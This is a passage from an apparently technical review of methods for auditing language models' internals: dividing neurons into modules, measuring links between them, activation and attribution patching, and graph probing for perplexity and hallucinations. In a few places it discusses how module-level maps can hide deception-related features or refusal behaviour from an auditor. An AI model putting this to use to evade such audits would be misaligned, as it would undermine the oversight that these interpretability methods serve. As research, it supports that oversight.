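Yu and colleagues tested IterD on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 5 to 20 modules. With ten modules in the largest model, L was 25.2 million, against 16.9 million for the best of five standard clustering methods. This was expected, since only IterD was designed to maximise L. In a more independent test, they recorded the average activity of each of the ten modules for each prompt, and trained a simple classifier on these ten numbers to identify the prompt's category, such as maths or translation. The classifier was right on 75.4% of new prompts with IterD's modules, against 73.4%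 with the best competing division. With 15 modules, the figures were 82.4% and 79.1%.

The modules help distinguish inputs, but only slightly better than modules from much simpler methods. These scores were computed without changing the model, so they don't show whether a "maths" module is needed for maths. When the researchers raised the number of modules from 10 to 20, a programming module split into narrower ones, including one for debugging, and a writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. This is some evidence that the modules follow real differences between kinds of text. The objective also makes assumptions that may be false. B favours modules of similar size even if the model's functions differ greatly in size, and every neuron must be assigned to a module, including any that serve all topics equally.

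### Grouping neurons by their effects

Neurons can be active together without affecting the same predictions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated effect on predictions. For each of ten million prompts, the researchers multiplied each MLP neuron's activity by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's top prediction is to that neuron, and took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared in these lists together far more often than expected by chance, then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups at six resolutions.

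They tested the resulting groups, of up to 128 neurons, on new prompts. A group passed only if removing it changed the prediction substantially and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are almost always important, changed it little. Removing those layers' MLP neurons, including the group, also had to affect the prediction. One group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average, while keeping them and removing nearly all of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers changed it by 0.08.

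On 10.3% of prompts, the method found a small group that passed for at least one layer. It found none on the rest, so it describes certain behaviours very well but is far from a map of the whole model. It also examines only the last token's position, so it misses groups that work across several positions.

Shilov and colleagues compared small groups of neurons based on effects with groups based on activity alone. The groups based on effects passed on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% when neurons were shuffled between the groups. Groups based on activity alone passed on only 2.5% to 2.7%, no better than the shuffled ones. The test covers only small groups and single predictions, so it does not rule out broad topic modules like those of Yu and colleagues, but it is a good reason not to assume that neurons that are active together do a job together.

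### Groups of features

Features mix concepts less than neurons do, but finding them requires training a sparse dictionary on the model's activity, and the map omits anything the dictionary fails to capture. Researchers must then cluster the features, which raises the same problem as clustering neurons. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped features by how often they occur together, using five measures of co-occurrence, and found a group for code and mathematics with all five. But features can occur together just because texts combine certain topics.

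*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead groups features that repeatedly play the same role in different circuits. For the behaviour of continuing a numbered sequence, one group helped to recognise an opening bracket and another contained features for repeated patterns. These groups are closer to functions, but the analyst must trace many circuits before drawing the map, so the map saves much less work.

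### What mixed modules hide

Most of these methods put each neuron in a single module. As a test case, Shilov and colleagues used 28 neurons that earlier researchers had found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons perform addition in ordinary sums, and many of them also do so in questions about hours, weekdays and months. If a map assigns them all to an arithmetic module, the calendar module is missing neurons that the model uses for calendar questions. Ablating the arithmetic module then also breaks the model's answers to those questions, and an auditor may infer a link between the two modules when the same neurons perform both tasks.

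Averaging activity across a module can easily hide functions that only a few neurons perform. If 20 neurons in a module of 10,000 respond to attempts at deception, and all 20 double their activity, the module's average activity rises by only about 0.2%, assuming the neurons are otherwise equally active. An auditor looking at the module-level map would probably miss the change.

Assigning each neuron to a single group also discards measured information. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, described the activity of neurons in several language models with 64 shared patterns, then assigned each neuron to its strongest pattern. In the Llama models, combinations of the patterns left about half of the variation in activity unexplained, and assigning each neuron to one pattern also leaves out its weaker ones.

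Researchers disagree about how much mixing matters at the level of single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as dictionary features can. If that holds widely, neurons are a reasonable starting point, and much of the problem with mixing comes from grouping them into large modules that share no neurons. Overlapping modules, as in ICA, reduce this problem, but the auditor then has to account for shared neurons whenever they ablate a module.

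### Checking a division

An auditor can begin by finding modules separately in two samples of similar text and measuring how well they match. Liu and colleagues made ten template modules from 100 texts, then looked for similar modules in individual new texts. They counted two modules as a match if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in the two combined. This threshold is lenient, since two modules of 100 neurons need to share only 34. Across four kinds of text, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and that short texts contain too little data to recover these divisions. That may be right, but until tests on longer texts confirm it, the modules of ChatGLM3-6B, the largest model, have not passed this check.

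Next, the auditor should repeat the search with different random seeds. Many divisions score almost equally well, so a single run may return an arbitrary one. Neurons that end up together in nearly every run form a dependable core, and the auditor can mark the others as uncertain. The same test should include small changes to γ and to the rounding of link strengths. Retraining the model from a new seed is a further check, but it takes much more compute, and the auditor then has to match modules by what they do because the neurons' numbering is arbitrary.

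The search finds high-scoring divisions even in random networks, so a high Q alone is not evidence of real modules. The auditor needs to compare the map with shuffled versions, and the right shuffle depends on the claim. Shuffling the weights within each layer, as Filan and colleagues did, tests whether the wiring is more modular than its mix of strong and weak weights alone would produce. For a map based on activity, shuffling the order of the prompts separately for each neuron removes joint activity but keeps each neuron's own range of activity. Shuffling neurons between finished modules, as Shilov and colleagues did, tests whether it matters which neurons are in which module.

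## Measuring the links between modules

After choosing the modules, the auditor has to quantify the link between each pair. In a language model, the auditor can compute structural, functional and effective links for the same two modules, but the results often disagree. The three kinds of link also differ greatly in the work they take to compute. Structural links require only the weights, functional links require a sample of text, and effective links require extra runs in which the auditor alters the model.

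### Products of weights

Suppose a neuron in an early MLP adds to the residual stream along a direction u, and a neuron in a later MLP takes its input from the stream along a direction v. The structural link between them is the product

w = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

The link between two neurons is how much the later neuron's input rises when the earlier neuron's activity rises by one, counting only the direct path. It is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights, u, and the later neuron's input weights, v. If u = (1, 0, 2) and v = (0.5, 3, −0.25), the link is 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. The later neuron uses both entries that the earlier one changes, but the two contributions cancel.

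When two modules each have many neurons, the analyst stacks the directions into matrices and multiplies them to get every neuron-to-neuron link. The module-level link is the square root of the sum of the squares of these links. Dividing it by the norm of each matrix stops modules with large weights from dominating the map. An attention head needs several such links because separate matrices determine where it attends and what it copies.

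The calculation takes one matrix multiplication per pair of modules and requires no text. But like clustering by weights, it doesn't account for indirect paths or for neurons that are rarely active.

### Correlations and co-activation counts

For functional links, the analyst runs the model on a sample of text and records one number per module for each token or prompt, such as the average size of its activity. Biswas and Shlizerman (2021), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, give the standard formulas. The Pearson correlation between modules A and B is

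r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (bₜ − b̄)² ]

where aₜ and bₜ are the two activities on sample t, and ā and b̄ are their averages. One pass over the text is enough for the entire map, since the model computes every module's activity anyway. With 10,000 independent samples, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.01. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

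While a transformer processes a fixed text, a later layer cannot influence an earlier one, but something else may still influence modules in both.

Partial correlation tries to deal with this by removing whatever A and B share with the other modules on the map. The analyst puts the covariances of all modules into one matrix and inverts it. If γ stands for the entries of the inverse,

ρ = −γ_AB / √(γ_AA × γ_BB)

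This requires more samples than modules, and many more if some modules have nearly the same activity, because the inversion then magnifies sampling errors. Which links rank as strongest can depend heavily on which of the two measures is used. *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* compared the strongest 3% of links by each measure in five people's brain scans, and the two sets overlapped by 62% at most.

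Features are inactive on most tokens, so analysts often measure the link between two features by counting the tokens that activate both. Raw counts tend to be higher for common features, so they need to be compared with the count expected by chance. If feature A is active on 1,000 of a million tokens and feature B on 2,000, about 2 tokens would activate both by chance. An actual count of 400 is 200 times that, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.28.

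### Ablation and patching

To measure an effective link, the researcher changes module A and reruns the model. F is a score for the output, usually the difference between two answers' logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The ablation effect of A is F when A is set to a baseline value, minus F in the ordinary run. To measure A's effect on module B, the researcher records B's activity instead of F. A single altered run shows A's effect on every later module, so a map of 50 modules takes 50 extra runs per input.

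The baseline can be zero or the module's average. Both are crude, because a module's activity reflects many facts about the input and ablation removes them all. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend using the module's activity on a second prompt that differs in one respect. To find the modules that recall where a landmark is, a researcher would:

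1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store its activity.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one module's activity with the stored value.
3. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the ordinary Colosseum run.
4. Repeat for each module.

The patching effect is

Δ = F(a′) − F(a)

where a is the module's activity on the Colosseum prompt and a′ its activity on the Louvre prompt. Both prompts are English statements about a place, so the swap mostly leaves that information alone. It also means that a module can be essential to the answer and have no patching effect, if it does the same thing on both prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the score or the way of altering the prompt could lead to different conclusions, so a measured link means little without a description of both.

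The direction of the swap matters too. Suppose the right answer, "Rome", requires both A and B. Copying either module's activity from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run breaks the answer, so the researcher finds both modules. Copying only one module's Colosseum activity into the Louvre run does not restore "Rome", because the other module is still wrong, so the researcher finds neither. If A or B alone is enough, the researcher finds neither with the first swap and both with the second. The hydra effect is an example of this second case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components make up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looks less than a third as important as it was.

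An effect of A on the output may also pass through B. A refinement called path patching isolates A's direct effect on a chosen target by letting the change in A reach only that target. It needs one run per pair of modules, so 50 modules in sequence would take 1,225 runs per input.

### Attribution patching

Patching becomes expensive for small components. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so measuring them all on 100 pairs of prompts takes 14,400 patched runs, and larger models have tens of thousands of neurons in a single layer. Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with an estimate:

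Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇F(a)

A backward pass, which developers also use in training, gives the gradient ∇F(a) for every component at once. The 100 pairs then take 200 ordinary runs and 100 backward passes. Attribution graphs use a related estimate for features.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between a and a′, which is often untrue of attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a weight of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their attention scores. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998, and a patch that lowers s to 0 cuts it to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015. This is about 3% of the actual change, so a decisive head can look irrelevant.

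*AtP* (2024) identified this kind of saturation as a source of false negatives and dealt with it by recomputing the attention weights exactly before applying the linear estimate. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used another remedy, averaging the gradient over points between the two values, with ten steps. In the example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of ten equal steps would give an estimate of −0.498 but require about ten times as much computation.

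Early checks on real models were discouraging. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for links between components accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were, on average, about double the exact effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the typical error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate.

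Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how later layers respond to the change, and found that the curvature of the patched component barely predicted the error. Their correction adds a term for how the gradient changes along the patch. This term requires one more backward pass, and the correction can be applied in several small steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error from 20% to 3.5% on a task that requires identifying who received an object. On factual recall in the same model, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. In one small model, a single-step correction doubled the error.

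Exact measurements of a few components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign on a single prompt. They patched a sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same computing time on exact checks of the largest estimates.

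An auditor can reasonably use attribution patching to draw up a shortlist of components, but should patch those components exactly before reporting any effect. Patching a random sample of the rest, as *AtP* recommends, gives an idea of how many important components the shortlist missed.

### A strong correlation with no effect

A small example shows how far apart functional and effective links can be. Modules A and B both copy a shared input z, which has variance 1, and the output Y copies B:

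A = z + 0.5e₁

B = z + 0.5e₂

Y = B + 0.5e₃

The e terms are independent noise with variance 1, so each copy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A and B each have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and Y has a variance of 1.5. A shares only z with the other two, so its covariance with each is 1, while B and Y have a covariance of 1.25. The correlations are therefore 1 / 1.25 = 0.80 between A and B, 1 / √(1.25 × 1.5) = 0.73 between A and Y, and 1.25 / √(1.25 × 1.5) = 0.91 between B and Y.

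| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation, z off the map | Partial correlation, z on the map | Effect of fixing the first module at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 | None |
| A–Y | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | None |
| B–Y | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Variance of Y falls from 1.5 to 0.25 |

A does not appear in the equations for B or Y, and removing it changes neither of them. A correlation map still shows three strongly linked modules.

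Partial correlation removes the false A–Y link because B carries everything that A and Y have in common. It does not remove the A–B link, because A and B share z, which is not on the map. Adding z removes that link in this example. In a real model, the auditor would have to know what z was, and averaging over a module may have erased it from the recordings.

Controlling for more modules can create false links. Suppose P and Q are independent, each with variance 1, and a later module R = P + Q + 0.5e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. P and Q have a correlation of zero, but their partial correlation given R is −0.80, because if R is high and P is low, Q was probably high. Since the layers are ordered, the analyst can partly avoid this error by controlling only for modules that come before the pair.

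### Two strong links that cancel

The opposite mistake is to leave out a link that exists. Suppose X affects the output both directly and through a module M that works against it:

M = X + 0.5e

Y = X − M

X again has variance 1 and e is independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = −0.5e, which does not contain X. X and Y therefore have zero correlation, even though the direct path has a strength of +1 and the path through M has a strength of −1. Ablating X doesn't change Y either, because the resulting change in M cancels the direct effect.

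If the researcher fixes M at its mean of zero, however, Y equals X. The correlation between X and Y rises from 0 to 1, and the variance of Y from 0.25 to 1. The original correlation of 0 accurately described X's total effect in the intact network but was a very bad guide to what would happen if M changed. If X promoted a dangerous answer and M suppressed it, an auditor who dropped X from the map would not expect that answer to appear when further training weakened M.

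Path patching finds this link because it changes X's contribution to Y while holding M fixed. The partial correlation of X and Y given M is 1, so it also reveals the link. Partial correlation works here because M is on the map and the relationships are linear, but an auditor can rarely count on both conditions.

### Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers have tested connectivity measures on artificial systems whose true connections they knew. Das and Fiete simulated a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, and varied only the overall connection strength. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), when the connections were strong, a wide range of inference methods inferred links between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. The error remained even with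 unlimited data from every neuron.

The cause was a mismatch between the network's actual behaviour and the behaviour the statistical model assumed, which the researchers consider inevitable with real systems. *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), a summary from their laboratory, the Fiete Lab, proposes a simple intervention on the network, briefly suppressing all of it and recording just afterwards, while the usual correlations are still weak.

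In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a chip used in early home computers, treating three video games as its behaviours. They knew the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them. Most pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, which suggested that they worked independently, but a model that assumed independence predicted very poorly how groups switched together.

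"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also includes something close to a module-level map. The map comes from averaging activity within five regions of the chip and applying Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another's future. Some of the resulting links were right, such as the effect of the registers, which hold numbers, on the accumulator, which collects results. But with the chip running one game, the method missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers, and with another game it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

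Ablation gave exact causal effects but was still misleading. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to need, but a researcher could easily have mistaken one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Ablation correctly predicted what would happen to these games under these conditions, but it did not identify what the transistors were for, and Jonas and Kording doubted that the results would carry over to other games. The same caution applies to a module whose removal stops a model's refusals on one set of prompts.

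Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, argue that brain recordings cannot support causal claims without interventions. Any correlation between two recorded signals could come from a third, unrecorded signal, and unrecorded neurons far outnumber recorded ones. The confounder can even reverse the correlation's sign. In their example, neuron A excites neuron B, but one state of attention makes A active and B quiet, and another does the opposite. Pooling the two states gives a negative correlation, as if A inhibited B. They object to terms such as "functional connectivity" and "information flow" partly because these suggest mechanisms that the calculations have not established.

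The argument is weaker for language models, where a researcher can record everything. It still applies to a map that reduces thousands of neurons to one average per module, because the discarded detail can be the missing third signal. Pooling prompts about code with prompts about medicine could also reverse a correlation, as pooling states of attention does.

### Networks that resemble the cortex

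Some researchers study the shape of the whole map instead of single links. Deng and Jin (2026), in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, mapped two small Gemma 3 models from Google, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They used transcoders, a sparse dictionary method that reproduces an MLP's output from its input, to obtain 16,384 features per MLP layer. They then linked features within a layer by how often they were active together over a million tokens of educational web text.

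Both models had four properties that neuroscientists associate with the cortex, at similar values. The networks were small-world, meaning that a feature's neighbours tend to be linked to one another and a few steps connect almost any two features. They also had distinct communities and a few hubs with very many links, and their functional links differed from their structural ones. Deng and Jin simplified the networks using the Laplacian renormalization group. *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) explains that this technique simulates diffusion along the links and merges nodes between which the diffusing quantity spreads easily. The resulting communities had recognisable meanings. Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict web text leads a model to develop an organisation that parallels the cortex.

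That is an interesting result about how networks organise themselves, but none of the four properties describes a model's behaviour. A model that refuses harmful requests and a version retrained to accept them could well both have all four.

Small-world structure is weak evidence of a shared design, because correlation maps readily produce it. If A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, then B and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28, so the map can contain triangles that the wiring lacks. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* describes how this inflates small-world scores. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012) found small-world functional maps in simple systems with random wiring, with scores similar to those reported for real networks. *Functional Network* (2022)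 found them in all the plain, fully connected neural networks it tested. Maps built from counts of joint activity have much the same problem, because features that respond to the same topic will form triangles. A fair test would compare the map with random data that have the same tendency to form triangles, as *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) recommends.

A property of the map says more about behaviour if the two vary together. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, linked attention heads whose activity was similar across questions, and scored each model's network by

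SWI = (C / C_random) × (E / E_random)

where C measures how often a head's neighbours are linked to each other, E is the average of 1 / distance over all pairs of heads, and the random values come from shuffled networks in which each head keeps its number of links. Models with a higher score did better on a reasoning test, and so did later training checkpoints of one model, Pythia-6.9B. The checkpoints are weak evidence, because almost everything about a model changes as it trains. The comparison between models is closer to what an auditor wants, and is similar in spirit to graph probing, which trains a predictor on correlation maps.

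Huang and colleagues also tested their map by removing weights. Of the most important quarter of heads in one model, 89% concentrated their links in few communities, compared with 37% of the other heads. When they spared heads of this kind while deleting weights, the model kept its performance better than with competing methods, with up to 20% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). The map therefore helps to choose which heads to keep, but the experiment doesn't establish that small-world structure causes good reasoning, since the same heads may matter for other reasons.

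Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used co-activation only to propose modules and then tested them by intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked features in adjacent layers whose activity correlated above 0.9 across a prompt's tokens. They dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens and treated each connected group that remained as a candidate module. When they ablated the group for China and amplified the group for Nigeria, the model gave Abuja as China's capital.

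These swaps produced the predicted answer 96% of the time for facts about countries, 75% for translations and 48% for changes to verbs. Swapping the operation instead of the verb worked much less often. The researchers never got the model to give a synonym, an antonym or a past tense this way, although the same correlation threshold had also picked out those groups.

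## Predicting performance from a correlation map

A small-world score reduces a correlation map to one number, but researchers can also keep all the links and train a predictor on them. Brain researchers do this to predict intelligence from tens of thousands of links. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used this method, which they call graph probing, to predict how well a language model does on a given text. Their predictions are far more accurate than those of the brain studies, but some of the possible reasons have little to do with how the model is organised.

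### From one text to a predicted perplexity

The probe's target is perplexity, which for a text of t tokens is

PPL = exp[ −(1/t) Σ ln pᵢ ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and better predictions mean a lower perplexity. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the method has five steps:

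1. Run the model on a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record one layer's hidden state, the residual stream, at every token. In the smallest GPT-2 this is a list of 768 numbers per token.
2. Correlate every pair of entries in the list across the tokens of the text, which gives 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 links.
3. Repeat this for about 10,000 texts, and compute the model's perplexity on each.
4. Train a probe on 80% of the texts to predict perplexity from the links. The probe is either linear or a network with one small hidden layer.
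5. Test it on the other 20%.

The probes trained on the links explained about 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity on the held-out texts (an R² of 0.85 to 0.91), compared with only about 40% to 43% for probes trained on the activations. The link probes' root-mean-square error was 30% to 39% of the error from always guessing the average, while the activation probes' was about 76%. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of links, R² was still above 0.6.

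These maps are much finer than a module-level map. Each map covers one layer and one text, and each node is a single dimension of the residual stream (Zheng and colleagues call it a neuron, but it is not an MLP neuron). Zheng and colleagues did not group the dimensions into modules, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy would remain after averaging. Averaging might remove much of it, because in the first version of the paper, texts with very different perplexities produced maps with similar overall link strength. The useful information therefore seems to lie in which particular dimensions correlate.

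The result concerns differences between inputs to one model, and its value is as evidence about what correlation maps contain. An auditor could not use it to rank models, because each probe works only for the model and layer it was trained on. It also doesn't save any work, because anyone who has run a model on a text to draw the map can compute the perplexity from the same run.

### An uneven comparison with activations

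The link probe for GPT-2 takes in 294,528 numbers per text, while the activation probe takes in 768, one per dimension. Even the strongest 1% of links amount to about 2,900 numbers. Testing on new texts guards against memorisation, but the inputs differ so much in size that it is unclear whether the links do better because relationships between dimensions matter or because a correlation table is a much fuller summary of the text's activity.

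A correlation depends on how two dimensions vary from token to token, which a single list of activations doesn't capture. A fairer baseline would include each dimension's variance across the text and enough other activation statistics to match the size of the link table. If this baseline closed the gap, the link table's advantage would have come from summarising the activations more fully.

### The map may describe the text

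Perplexity depends heavily on the text. Almost any model predicts boilerplate well and a list of unfamiliar names poorly. The text also determines the correlations, since repeated words produce repeated activity. A probe could therefore recognise an easy text from its correlation map without detecting anything about the model's abilities.

Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from the first version of the paper, in which Zheng and colleagues probed the Pythia models at different stages of training. Perplexity was already meaningfully predictable after 8 of 143,000 training steps. The smallest model's average perplexity was then about 43,000, close to what a model would get by giving each of its roughly 50,000 possible tokens equal probability. The researchers suggest that models may first form an informative network and then build their abilities on it. A simpler explanation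 is that even a nearly untrained network preserves basic statistics of the text, such as how often words repeat.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a system to match maps from different models that had processed the same text. It usually succeeded, and for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 it scored the map from the same text higher than a map from another text 91% of the time. They interpret this as a sign of shared structure and propose using maps to identify a model's relatives. The result also shows that much of the variation between maps is specific to the text and common to unrelated models.

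The same matching worked more than 96% of the time between a Pythia model and versions of it trained for up to 16,000 more steps, which changed the weights by as much as 8.7%. This helps identify copied models, but it may be a drawback for an auditor who wants a map that reacts to retraining. The extra steps were ordinary training, so the experiment does not show how a map would respond to training that targeted one behaviour.

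The probe could also be relying on text length. In many transformers, a few outlier dimensions have values far larger than the rest, often at the first token. Suppose that two otherwise unrelated dimensions vary with a standard deviation of 1, but both jump to 100 at the first token. That one token gives them a correlation of 0.97 in a text of 256 tokens, but 0.91 in a text of 1,024 tokens, where it is a smaller share of the data. The probe could then infer a text's length from the correlation, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because their later tokens have more context. Keeping all texts to one length and leaving out the first token would prevent this.

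### True and false answers

Zheng and colleagues applied the same idea to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They trained a linear probe on the full list of links to separate truthful from hallucinated answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. People wrote the dataset's true and false answers, which can differ in style as well as in truth. For instance, a false answer often states a myth confidently, while the true one hedges. The test therefore needs a control that uses only the text.

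He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) ran such controls in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, a follow-up on models that take in both images and text. Their probe was a graph neural network, which combines each node's information with that of the nodes linked to it. They trained it on MHaluBench, a set of answers about images, each labelled as hallucinated or not, and compared it with two simple classifiers that had no access to the model's activity.

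| Input to the classifier | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word embedding of the text | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| Length of the text | 50% | 63% | 64% |
| Correlation map | 79% | 91% | 91% |

The map contains more information than word choice and length, but averaged word embeddings are a weak control because they ignore word order and the image. He and colleagues did not include a probe on activations in this comparison, and they present the result as evidence of information in the map rather than as a competitive detector. The models also processed ready-made answers, so the experiment did not test what an auditor would want to know, which is whether the map gives a warning when a model is about to produce a false answer of its own.

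Their other results suggest that maps reflect the contents of an input better than the answer to a hard question about it. A probe on InternVL3-1B's map predicted the number of objects in simple computer-generated scenes with an R² of 0.999. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, no probe scored above 34%.

### Separating the text from the model

Zheng and colleagues tested on new texts, compared links with activations, varied the number of links, and repeated the analysis across model families. None of these controls distinguishes a difficult text from a model that is handling it badly. To separate the two, researchers could train one probe to predict model A's perplexity from A's own maps, and another to predict it from model B's maps on the same texts. If B's maps worked just as well, the first probe would mostly be measuring the text. This test would be especially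 informative if B were an untrained copy of A.

A stricter version would change the target to the difference

d = ln PPL_A − ln PPL_B

which cancels the difficulty that the two models share. If A and B have perplexities of 20 and 22 on one text, d is −0.10. If they have 60 and 50 on another, d is 0.18. The second text is harder for both models, but d is higher only because A does worse on it relative to B. The models should use the same tokens, as the Pythia models do, so that their perplexities are comparable.

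All the probes should receive the same number of inputs, so the researcher could compress the links and the activation statistics to short lists of equal length. Another probe should receive only properties of the text, such as word frequencies and repetition. If A's own maps predicted d better than B's maps, A's activation statistics or the text properties did, that would be good evidence that the links contain information about how A in particular processes the text.

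### Hub dimensions

Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the dimensions with the highest total link strength:

dᵢ = Σⱼ |rᵢⱼ|

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between dimensions i and j. Largely the same dimensions were hubs on every text. When the researchers silenced the top 1% by setting them to zero, accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 1% of a layer is only nine dimensions. An experiment in the first version of the paper raised GPT-2's perplexity by a factor of up to 263.

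Silencing almost any large part of a network does damage, so Zheng and colleagues compared silencing the hubs with silencing equal numbers of random dimensions and of the most active dimensions. On an object-counting task with LLaVA-1.5-7B, silencing the most active dimensions cut accuracy far below the random control, and silencing the hubs cut it further. He and colleagues found the same order in two other models. They also found that hubs recur across inputs more consistently than the most active dimensions.

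The hubs clearly matter to these models, but they may just be the outlier dimensions. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on these, including a 2021 paper by Timkey and van Schijndel that calls them "rogue dimensions". Two dimensions that jump at the same token correlate strongly, and if enough dimensions do this, they will all rank as hubs.

The comparison with the most active dimensions only partly rules this out. In the earlier example, two dimensions that both jump to 100 at one token in a text of 676 tokens (the average length for GPT-2) have a correlation of 0.94. But the jump raises each one's average activity only from 0.80 to 0.95, so a ranking by average activity could easily miss them. Researchers could settle this by listing the outlier dimensions separately, measuring their overlap with the hubs, and silencing hubs that are not outliers. When silencing a dimension, they should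 set it to its average instead of zero, since zero may be a very unusual value for a dimension that is always large.

When He and colleagues scaled a single hub in InternVL3-1B either up or down, accuracy fell on both naming colours and counting objects. Whatever the hubs turn out to be, damage this broad is evidence of general importance but little evidence of a specific role. The same is true of the transistors that every game on the simulated chip needed.

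He and colleagues tried to test a link as well as a hub. They took a strongly linked pair of dimensions and replaced one dimension's activity with its partner's, with random values, or with its partner's activity multiplied by −1. Accuracy barely changed with the partner's activity, fell moderately with random values, and fell most with the sign reversed. They concluded that the relationship between the two dimensions matters to the model. But the three replacements also differ in how much they change the activity. For two dimensions with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the average squared change is 2(1 − r), 2 and 2(1 + r). At r = 0.95 this is 0.1, 2 and 3.9, so the size of the change alone predicts the order they found. A better test would use replacements that change the activity by the same amount and differ only in whether they preserve the correlation.

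Of the dimensions Zheng and colleagues tested, one in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B came closest to having a specific role. They fixed individual dimensions at values from −2 to 2 and counted how many answers changed. Fixing this one changed 3.57 times as many answers on science and engineering questions as on social science questions. They found it by searching many dimensions for a selective one, so the ratio is probably exaggerated, and they call the finding preliminary. Measuring the ratio again on new questions would show how much of the difference is real.

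### Predicting the performance of whole models

An auditor would often rather know how one model compares with another. Researchers tried to predict this from correlation maps of image classifiers well before graph probing. In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate the gap between a network's performance on its training data and on new data, using only the training data. They correlated the activity of every pair of nodes, where a node was the average output of one filter in the network, and then measured the holes in the resulting map.

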